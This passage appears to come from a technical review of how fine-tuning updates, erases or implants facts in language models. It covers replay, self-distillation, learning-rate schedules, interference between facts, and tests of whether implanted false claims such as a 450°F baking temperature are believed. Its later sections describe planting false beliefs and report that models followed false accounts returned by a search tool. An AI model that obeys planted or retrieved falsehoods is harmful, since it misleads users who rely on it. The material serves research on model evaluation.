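To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning. The instructions covered academic questions, mathematics, coding, translation and following directions. During fine-tuning, half the examples in each step were new facts and half were these saved answers. The model minimized

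$$L=L_D+\lambda L_R,\qquad \lambda=0.25$$

where $L_D$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the new answers. $L_R$ measures how far the model has drifted from the original at each position in the saved answers. At a position with preceding text $h$, the drift is

$$\sum_v p_0(v\mid h)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v\mid h)}{p_\theta(v\mid h)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $p_0$ is the original model's probability, and $p_\theta$ is the current model's. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. This is a form of self-distillation, which penalizes a model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself.

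The researchers measured acquisition and forgetting. Acquisition is the gain, in percentage points, in correct answers to 512 reworded questions about the new facts. Forgetting is the average drop across five general tests. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 15.2 on acquisition and 28.1 on forgetting. InstructReplay scored about the same on acquisition, at 15.5, but only 2.4 on forgetting.

LoRA was not a good substitute for replay, with 5.1 points of acquisition and 13.7 of forgetting.

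Shi and colleagues also varied what the models replayed:

| Replayed material | Change on IFEval | Forgetting | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Text the original model wrote with no prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, with answers from an existing dataset | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions, with the original model's own answers | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

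Text that a model writes without a prompt resembles its pretraining data, so the second row is the closest test of whether general text protects an assistant. This text prevented about two thirds of the drop on IFEval. The dataset's answers protected the model less than its own answers did, even when the researchers used the ordinary next-token loss for both (7.5 points of forgetting versus 3.1). This fits Marek and colleagues' result with substitute pretraining data, since in both cases the model had to learn someone else's text.

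InstructReplay used much more old material than the 1% rule suggests. The saved answers came to about 3 million tokens per model, roughly ten times as many as the new answers, but they had only a quarter of the new answers' weight in the loss. The researchers also tried larger weights, and at a weight of 4, one model lost a quarter of its acquisition. They tried no smaller weights except zero, so a smaller one might also work.

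The general tests covered much the same abilities as the replayed instructions, so it is unclear whether the method protects others, such as refusing dangerous requests. The researchers also tested only short question-answer pairs. Plain documents of 500 tokens may do less damage to an assistant's style, because they do not teach it to reply in one sentence. A developer using documents to update beliefs could still add saved answers to the mixture with little extra work, because one set works for every later update to the same model.

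### Controlling forgetting through the learning rate

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting because each step changes the weights less, but the model needs more steps to learn. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, once the rate was below a certain point, halving it doubled the number of steps needed without further benefit. With replay, they could train quickly at a high rate with little forgetting.

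Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a method for developers who have no old data to replay. Their method, called FINCH, lowers the learning rate when the training loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. It rests on an upper limit for the forgetting that one training step can cause:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}+C_2\,\eta_i^2L_i$$

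Here $\Delta L_{\text{old}}$ is the increase in loss on old tasks at step $i$, $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The argument is that each step changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the training text, which is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. A small change to the weights can in turn change the old predictions only by a limited amount.

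To keep the first term from growing when the loss is high, FINCH sets

$$\eta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

where $\bar L_i$ is a running average of the batch losses, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ caps the rate. The developer chooses $\eta_{\text{base}}$ by trial runs. Ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the cap, a fall in loss from 4 to 0.25 makes the learning rate four times as high.

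One test taught models facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change on four general tests. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese assistant, were:

| Training method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Standard, with a lower learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

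FINCH also did well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reaching 84.3% on the new facts with an average drop of 1.2 points, compared with 9.0 for standard training. Across both models and three kinds of task, it reduced total forgetting by 93%. FINCH still worsened the match between Qwen3-4B's stated confidence and its accuracy. A standard measure of this mismatch rose by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 for standard training.

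The formula for the upper limit does not show that this schedule is the best, since actual forgetting may be well below the limit. The evidence for FINCH comes mainly from experiments on models with at most 8 billion parameters. FINCH may also make less difference with synthetic documents. In a 500-token article about Burnham, only a few tokens are surprising, so the average loss probably falls much less during training than with short answers, and the learning rate would change less too.

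Developers who lack the original training data can usually still use replay by having the model they are fine-tuning write the replay text. InstructReplay needs only a list of general instructions, though it doubles the number of examples in each training step. FINCH adds almost no overhead to a training run, but choosing its base rate requires trial runs. The two methods are compatible, but neither study tested them together.

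## Keeping the facts the model already knew

A fine-tuned model can keep its scores on general tests and still lose individual facts. After training on news about ministers, it might place a city in the wrong country, even though the news never mentioned that city. Researchers who study this problem often call these errors hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

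In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on short questions and answers about a mix of facts it knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its errors on other facts rose roughly in proportion to the number it learned. In the worst case, every training fact was unknown and the researchers trained until the model had learned them. It then answered 55.8% of questions about well-known facts correctly, compared with 95.6% if they stopped early. Early stopping is little use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, because it has learned few of them by then.

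### When the old facts disappear

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Their questions asked which country a place is in, what a country's capital is, and which language or country a creative work comes from. They put each question to the original model 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt, then formed three sets:

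| Set | Original model's answers | In the training data? | What accuracy on it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (8,000 facts) | Always correct | Yes | Learning the question format |
| Unknown (8,000 facts) | Never correct | Yes | Learning new facts |
| Held-out | Always correct | No | Keeping old facts |

In the first one or two passes through the training data, a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned new facts that it hadn't known before training, its accuracy on those rose to 95%, while its accuracy on held-out facts fell to 78%. The decline stopped once it had learned the new facts. When the researchers trained on known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed near its peak and ended at 96%, so learning the new facts caused the loss.

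Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Their held-out accuracy ended at 85% to 86%, compared with 95% to 97% after training only on known facts.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely. The small model's accuracy fell from 64% to 43% on facts that it had originally got right under some prompts but not others. A test of famous facts would therefore understate the damage. Training on known facts alone also cut accuracy on the most weakly known facts, from about 16% to 5%, while training on the mixture of known and unknown facts left it at about 14%.

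### Guessing, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for why a model loses facts it already knew during fine-tuning. The model may learn to guess, because fine-tuning rewards it for answering every question, even when it doesn't know the answer. Its storage may be limited, so new facts displace old ones. Or learning a new fact may disturb the stored facts about similar items.

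Some earlier evidence suggested that models learn to guess when they are trained on new facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, increased its errors on unrelated kinds, such as who founded a company. They concluded that the model was learning to give answers that its knowledge did not support. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 3,000 new facts and found that it then seldom declined to answer.

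Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the explanations. They taught the small Qwen model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training procedure were the same for both. If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds of name should do similar damage. If it were running out of space, the damage should grow with the number of facts, whatever the names looked like.

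The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real held-out places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand places to a million. Replacing the country names in the answers with invented names or random labels made almost no difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers.

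They also tried names between these extremes, by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind:

| Place names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
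|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The results are strong evidence against a general shortage of space, since the model stored a million facts about random identifiers while forgetting little of what it already knew. They are weaker evidence against guessing, because a model can easily tell a random identifier from a name and could learn to guess only when it sees an identifier. But the graded results fit interference well, and we wouldn't expect them from a general habit of guessing.

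Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the loss of accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. They taught a model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on reasoning exercises about other people it hadn't been taught about. Accuracy on the same kind of exercise about the people it had been taught about fell by about 26 points. It fell by 17 points on exercises with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7 on exercises with the same meaning but different wording. As the model began its answer, its attention to the person's name was also lower, and its attention to the surrounding words was higher. Adding a penalty that held the attention layers' outputs steady made the errors less frequent.

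Kaplan and colleagues kept the question wording fixed, so this mechanism can't explain the difference they found between names and identifiers. The two experiments probably show the same kind of interference, which comes from the name in the question in Kaplan's experiment and from the words around the name in the other. This interference could also explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage to unrelated facts, since their questions were all short and similar in form.

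### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as a city, has an internal vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. A matrix $W$ stores the facts, and the score of an answer is

$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}W k_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it takes one training step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$. The score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ then changes by

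$$\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u_j\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_j,\;k_h\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The angle brackets denote inner products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. Milan's old answer survives as long as "Italy" still scores higher.

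These changes add up as the model learns many new facts. The model is more likely to forget an old fact when the learning rate is higher and when the sum of the squared overlaps between that fact's key and the new facts' keys is larger. It is less likely to forget the fact if the correct answer originally had a larger lead, which fits the heavier losses among facts the model knew less securely.

The theory predicts which names do more damage, but not how much. Putting the measured similarities into the sum gives about 5,000 (10,000 × 0.71²) for 10,000 name-like places and about 200,000 for a million random identifiers. The identifiers should therefore do far more harm, but they did less. One likely reason is that the measured similarities include a component that almost all inputs share. Pushes through that component towards many different countries would mostly cancel out.

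### Training only the attention layers

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, alternates between layers of attention heads and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward layers play a large part in storing facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tried freezing some of the weights, so that training could change only the rest. They also tested several other methods on the original mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts:

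| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalty on moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because it kept the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the question format and answered questions about the known training facts with 94.6% accuracy. Freezing other combinations of weights gave intermediate results, and the model forgot more old facts whenever it learned more new ones. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so protecting the old facts required training only one of the four matrices in each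 attention layer.

Freezing doesn't help a developer teach a model that Andy Burnham is prime minister, but it could help afterwards if the developer wants to change the tone or format of the model's answers without disturbing the facts it has learned.

### Penalizing drift from an earlier copy

Self-distillation allowed the model to learn the new facts at little cost to the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format. They save a frozen copy, then continue training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

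$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v q_t(v)\,\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. The sum over tokens $v$ in the second term is the drift measure that Shi and colleagues used. It compares the frozen copy's probability, $q_t$, with the current model's, $p_t$, and the loss averages this sum over the $T$ positions in the training examples. The temperature $\tau$ adjusts both sets of probabilities before the comparison. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.5, which gives more weight to the most likely tokens, and $\lambda$ to 1.

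Kaplan and colleagues calculate the penalty on the fine-tuning examples rather than on saved answers to general instructions. They therefore need no separate replay data, but they need a set of facts that the model already knows.

With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The frozen copy has to be taken after the model has learned the question format but before later passes make it start to forget. When the researchers used the original model as the frozen copy, the new model learned more slowly and did worst on the old facts.

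The penalty worked almost as well when applied only to the 76 tokens that the frozen copy considered most likely at each position. Applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. This suggests that the main thing to preserve is the ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy above Greece for Milan. A penalty on changes in the weights can't target that ranking, which may be why it helped so little.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried more realistic data, 15,000 instruction-following examples in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard training ended 7.4 points below the highest held-out accuracy in any of the runs, while self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it and attention-only training ended 0.9 points below it. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to reference answers 52% of the time, compared with 51% for standard training and 47% for attention-only training.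 The differences between 52% and 51%, and between 1.7 and 0.9 points, are too small to mean much because the tests used only 200 instructions and 229 facts.

### Letting the model write its own training answers

*MixSD*, a method from May 2026, changes the training text instead of the loss. *MixSD* argues that standard fine-tuning does damage because it forces a model to copy phrasing it would rarely produce itself. The original model therefore writes the training answers, one token at a time. At each position, the program gets one candidate token from the model with the new fact in its prompt and another from the model without it. It picks the token generated without the fact with probability $m$, the mixing rate, and otherwise picks the other token.

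If asked for the prime minister of the United Kingdom, the model might start with "The current prime minister is" under either prompt, and the two candidates would probably differ only at the name. Most of the training answer is then text to which the model already assigns high probability. In the researchers' factual data, the original model assigned very low probability to 27% to 42% of the tokens in standard training answers, compared with 4% to 8% at a mixing rate of 0.3.

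They taught three Qwen3 models facts about invented people, places and organizations, then averaged their scores on five general tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. At a mixing rate of 0.5, the results were:

| Parameters | General score: original | Standard | MixSD | New facts recalled: standard | MixSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 56.5 | 14.3 | 40.3 | 99% | 97% |
| 4 billion | 82.6 | 43.2 | 77.5 | 100% | 89% |
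| 8 billion | 72.2 | 46.1 | 72.4 | 100% | 97% |

A higher mixing rate protected the 4-billion-parameter model slightly better, but the model learned fewer facts. After standard training on a larger set of facts, about half of the smallest model's errors on the general-knowledge test MMLU were invented names from the training data that had nothing to do with the questions. With MixSD, such answers made up at most 3.4% of its errors.

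These general scores aren't a substitute for Kaplan and colleagues' held-out questions. But *MIXSD* also tests replacing facts that the model already knows with new ones, which Kaplan and colleagues did not test. At a mixing rate of 0.3, the two larger models learned the replacements about as well as with standard training and kept more than 90% of their general performance.

The mixing rate matters more for replacements, because the original model has a definite old answer. Suppose it gives "Burnham" a probability of $q$ and "Starmer" the rest, and that with the fact in its prompt it always answers "Burnham". Over many sampled training answers, "Burnham" appears with frequency

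$$p=(1-m)+mq$$

and the next-token loss is lowest when the model matches that frequency. With $q$ at 20%, a mixing rate of 0.3 gives "Burnham" 76%, a rate of 0.5 gives it 60%, and a rate of 0.7 gives it 44%, which is too little to overtake "Starmer".

Self-distillation involves the same compromise. At a temperature of 1, its loss is lowest at the same probability, with $m=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 therefore gives "Burnham" 60%, and Kaplan and colleagues' lower temperature raises this to about 65%. Always choosing the most probable token would then produce "Burnham", but sampling would still produce "Starmer" about a third of the time. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model did not know, where there was usually no strong old answer to preserve. For a change of prime minister, a developer could apply the penalty only to text about other subjects, and not to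 the documents about the new fact.

### Adding known facts at the end

Training on some known facts can also protect other known facts, and this seems to work best late in training. Dang and colleagues first trained a model entirely on unknown facts, then finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. The model's accuracy on other known facts nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts evenly through the training data helped less. A 5% share at the end still worked much better than the even mixture. It also protected kinds of fact that were missing from the final data, so the benefit didn't come only from rehearsing particular answers.

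They also found that a small set of new facts could seriously damage the model's existing knowledge if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. A developer adding facts about 20 new ministers might therefore include facts about some ministers the model already knows.

Adding too many known facts to the training data can slow the learning of new ones. Pletenev and colleagues found that a model lost fewer old facts when they added known facts to its LoRA training data. But when they added ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the model learned only 48% of the new facts after ten passes, compared with 98% without the additions. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell despite the added facts.

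### Twenty facts in sequence

A developer who updates a model every month also needs each update to survive the next ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA update and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

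The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated a statement of each fact in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and answers, a practical consequence, and a contrast with the ordinary rule that the fact breaks. After training the model on the twentieth fact, they tested it on the other nineteen with questions that required it to recall, apply or combine them.

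The model answered 1% of these questions correctly with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

Varied text also helps a model use a fact in the first place, so the earlier facts might have survived simply because the model had learned them better. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the data for the original fact and the later ones separately. They repeated this with 24 original facts. Accuracy on the original fact at the end was:

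| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The data for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the data for the original fact made no clear difference. Careful documents about Burnham's appointment would therefore do little to protect against a careless update the following month.

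Part of the reason may be that 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, a difference O'Neill and colleagues did not control for. But the size of the change is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the *MIXSD* experiments, it correlated only weakly with the loss of general ability (0.02 to 0.34). The direction of the change was a better predictor. A measure of how far training had moved the weights to which the original model was most sensitive had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.82 with the loss.

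Reducing the overlap between LoRA updates did little to preserve earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues tried a method that makes each update act on different directions in the model's internal activations from earlier updates. It reduced the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it. Even without the method, the overlap was below 1% of its maximum, so there was little to remove.

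Even with varied examples, the model could not answer more than half the questions about earlier facts, and its score on 100 general questions fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty updates. These updates were much smaller than a full run of synthetic document fine-tuning and included no ordinary web text, so the rate of forgetting could be quite different in practice. A developer could avoid stacking updates by retraining the original model each month on all the news accumulated so far. This takes more compute each month, but no item is then exposed to a later update.

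### Erased or out of reach

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have lost the fact, or the fact may still be in its weights, with something else now preventing it from determining the answer. The difference matters to a developer because restoring access to a fact is easier than teaching it again.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of facts that their model no longer used. In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. They measured the log-probability the model gave to a plain statement of each of these facts. In the median case, the statement kept 69% of the increase in log-probability from the original training. If training had raised the log-probability by 10, for example, the statement would still be about 1,000 times as probable as before training, but only about 1/22 as probable as just after it.

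The wrong answers also suggest that newer facts were interfering with recall of the older ones. Of 327 wrong answers about these forgotten facts, 69% contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The evidence is indirect, because a model can recognize a sentence without being able to produce the fact in it. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

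In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recovered some forgotten facts. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. Each attribute, such as hometown, had its own list of possible answers, with one half used for the first group and the other half for the second. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

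Recall of the first group collapsed almost at once. Recall partly recovered as the model learned the new people, although the training data no longer mentioned the first group. It then declined slowly and did not recover again. When the new people's answers came from both halves of the list, recall of the first group declined slowly, without the collapse and recovery.

Two changes in the model's internal activations explain this. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model towards the same half of the answers. Questions about old and new people have similar wording, so the activations for old facts also shift, all in the same direction. The model then favours the new answers over the old ones, although most of the information that distinguishes one old fact from another remains. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, this common shift starts to interfere with them, and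 further training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, the activations for each old fact also change in small, separate ways, and these changes build up and cause the slow, lasting decline. Subtracting the common shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on real facts it had known before fine-tuning. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered, as before, when they taught the model random facts about invented people, but it fell and never recovered when they taught the model the manufacturers of real products. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the general push keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't undo it.

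Most of the old facts that the model lost while learning about products were still in its weights. For each weight matrix, Palit and colleagues calculated the total change from fine-tuning and removed the strongest direction of that change. This brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones. The test on real facts used only one model, with about a billion parameters.

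These results suggest that the losses in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments may have been mostly the slow, lasting kind. The new and old facts had the same kinds of answer, such as countries, and accuracy on the old facts fell without recovering. Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether some of the old facts had become harder to recall rather than disappearing.

Documents about one appointment are closer to the case that produced the collapse, because they all push the model towards the same name. If a model fine-tuned on them starts to name Burnham as prime minister of Canada, it has probably not lost the Canadian fact. More training on the same documents is unlikely to correct the error, because a general push towards "Burnham" still helps the model predict them. Adding documents that name the leaders of other countries would push the model to limit that answer to questions about the United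 Kingdom.

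## Testing whether the belief has changed

A fine-tuned model that tells users to bake cakes at 450°F may have learned the claim, or only a reply to that one question. Slocum and colleagues distinguish these cases with a series of increasingly demanding tests. An evaluator would start with direct questions because they take little effort, then give the model tasks that depend on the claim, and finally try to make it abandon the claim.

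### Questions, tasks and estimates

Direct questions can be open-ended, such as how hot an oven should be for a sponge cake, or multiple choice, with 350°F and 450°F as options. For open-ended questions, a judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compares each answer with descriptions of the false world and the real one. It classifies the answer by which world it fits and sets ambiguous answers aside.

High scores on these questions are weak evidence of belief, since the original Llama model also scored well when prompted to pretend it held the belief.

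The next tests are downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample cake recipe. Each request lists tools and requirements, as a real one would, and the temperature is one detail among many. Causal implication questions are about a consequence of the claim but don't mention the claim. For example, the model might be asked what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. Fermi estimates are rough calculations in several steps, such as estimating the bakery's maintenance budget.

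The judge follows different rules for different tests, so scores from different tests are not comparable. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers rely on the false claim of 450°F, 10 rely on the correct 350°F, and 60 don't depend on either. In the downstream tasks, the judge leaves out those 60, and the score is 75%. In the causal questions, it usually counts them as agreeing with the real world, which would give 30%.

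### Pressing the model to give the claim up

The simplest way to apply pressure is to change the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues tell the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false and should use common sense and first principles to answer according to what it actually believes. Then they repeat the open questions.

In the critique test, researchers show the model an answer that contains the false claim, ask what is wrong with it, and then ask for a corrected answer. Models sometimes found the error more easily when the prompt attributed the answer to another model than to the model being tested.

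In the four-turn debate test, a second model looks for contradictions that follow from the claim and argues that it is false. Against the baking claim, it might point out that a cake at 450°F would burn on the outside before the middle set. In one published debate, about the false claim that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment by 52% to 48%, the opponent asked how such a narrow vote could have had such immediate legal effects. The SDF model stood by the result and attributed it to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its universe context. A model given the claim only in its prompt finally conceded that its account was problematic, though it never gave the real result.

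Slocum and colleagues also tested the models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. Assistants are trained to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a claim has a reason to stop. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the model instructed to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model. This is probably the behavioral test that best distinguishes belief from pretending.

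Other kinds of pressure had little effect. Adding up to ten unrelated clauses to a question did not weaken the models' belief, which is evidence against the idea that they had only learned to react to certain keywords. When the researchers pointed out known facts that contradicted a claim, the models often accepted both the claim and the facts, and said vaguely that a nuanced understanding was needed.

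### More time to think

A model might hold on to a false claim only because it answers too quickly to notice the problems with it. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to think critically about its knowledge and varied the amount of thinking in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of reasoning.
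- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis.
- They told the model to think for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to use a fixed number of tokens.

None of these consistently reduced belief. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One answer about cakes included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

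The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. They also suggest a less favorable explanation for the result, which is that reasoning training may never have rewarded models for questioning their own premises. Models trained to question them could behave differently. The experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can work on a problem for far longer than 1,200 tokens.

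### Prompts, weight edits and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues ran the main tests on models that had received the same 24 claims in three ways. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. They trained the SDF models on the usual 40,000 documents. For direct weight editing, they used a method called AlphaEdit.

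AlphaEdit treats one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer as a store of associations. The matrix turns a key $k$, which represents the subject of a sentence, into a value that leads the model to the object. To replace "350°F" with "450°F" after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", the method looks for a change $\Delta$ such that

$$(W+\Delta)\,k=v_{\text{new}},\qquad \Delta K_0=0$$

where $v_{\text{new}}$ is the value for 450°F and the columns of $K_0$ are keys from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition is there to protect other knowledge, because it keeps the matrix's output the same for those samples.

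| Test | Claim in the prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, implications and estimates | Uses most claims | Mostly fails to use them | Uses most claims |
| Instruction to doubt the training | Belief falls sharply | Weak belief | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text | Often rejects the claim | Weak belief | Misses the error except in the least plausible claims |
| Four-turn debate | Often abandons the claim | Weak belief | Keeps most claims |

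SDF failed mostly on the egregious claims. It did well with subtle claims and with claims about events before and after the cutoff. However, the original model already favored many of the after-cutoff claims, so high scores on those are weaker evidence of the training's effect.

An evaluator who checks only whether the model uses the claim will therefore find a prompt as good as SDF. The difference appears when the model is pushed to question the claim. In another exchange about Kansas, the researchers asked models to find the false belief in a text that reported the amendment's approval. The prompted model replied that voters had in fact rejected the amendment. The SDF model made a confused remark about the timing of the resulting ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

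The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method changes one association at a time, so the researchers had to break each universe context into single-sentence edits. Short edits lacked the context that would have connected them into one story. Longer edits made the key less specific, because the key is the model's activation at the end of the subject, which also carries information about everything before it in the sentence. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't help. AlphaEdit is better suited to changing "Starmer" to "Burnham" after "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", but that edit would still have to affect answers about the cabinet or about who used to be mayor of Greater Manchester.

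### Rejecting a law and still using it

A model can pass some tests of whether it believes a claim and fail others. The Llama model trained on the cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the cube law and asked for a critique, it correctly said the law was false. Claude 3.5 Haiku had similarly mixed results in Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments.

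The model doesn't believe the cube law by this reference's definition, because its behavior isn't consistent. Reporting only that would be misleading, though, because a user who asked the model for help with an orbit would get the wrong answer. Scores for each test are more useful to a developer than a single verdict.

Testing a model's beliefs is difficult partly because every test is also a prompt, and prompts can change what a model treats as true. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini a fictional role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secret facility, and it almost always dropped the role once they told it to stop role-playing. But when they told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect.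 They conclude that a plausible prompt can sometimes change a model's beliefs for the length of a conversation, and that it is similarly hard to establish what a fine-tuned model believes.

A model told to doubt its training because it was fine-tuned on something false may guess that the more surprising answer is the false one, regardless of what it would tell an ordinary user. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same warning before questions about true but surprising facts that the model learned in pretraining. If the model also rejects those facts, the test is measuring suggestibility.

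Slocum and colleagues found this kind of suggestibility when they tested models with evidence from the web. They gave a model, acting as an agent, a search tool that returned a detailed, true account contradicting the implanted claim, and the model's belief in the claim fell substantially. But when the tool returned the false account to the original model, which had not been trained on the claim, that model accepted most kinds of false claim about as readily as the trained model had accepted the truth. The models tended to follow whatever the search returned. Web documents had the strongest effect of all the ways to present evidence, and system prompts had the weakest.

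Passing these tests does not show how a belief will affect further training either. In *Shallow Beliefs*, scores on adapted versions of the tests did not predict later learning.

### Truth probes

A model might act as if a claim were true while its internal activity still marks the claim as false. Researchers look for such a difference with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activation values at the end of a statement, the probe calculates

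$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A probe of this kind can use only one direction in the space of activations. It calls a statement true if the activations lie far enough along that direction.

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements that sort real companies, artists, plants and other things into categories. The statements were unrelated to the implanted claims. The researchers then turned two-option questions about each claim into pairs of statements, one with the false answer and one with the real answer. The implant succeeded on a pair only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false.

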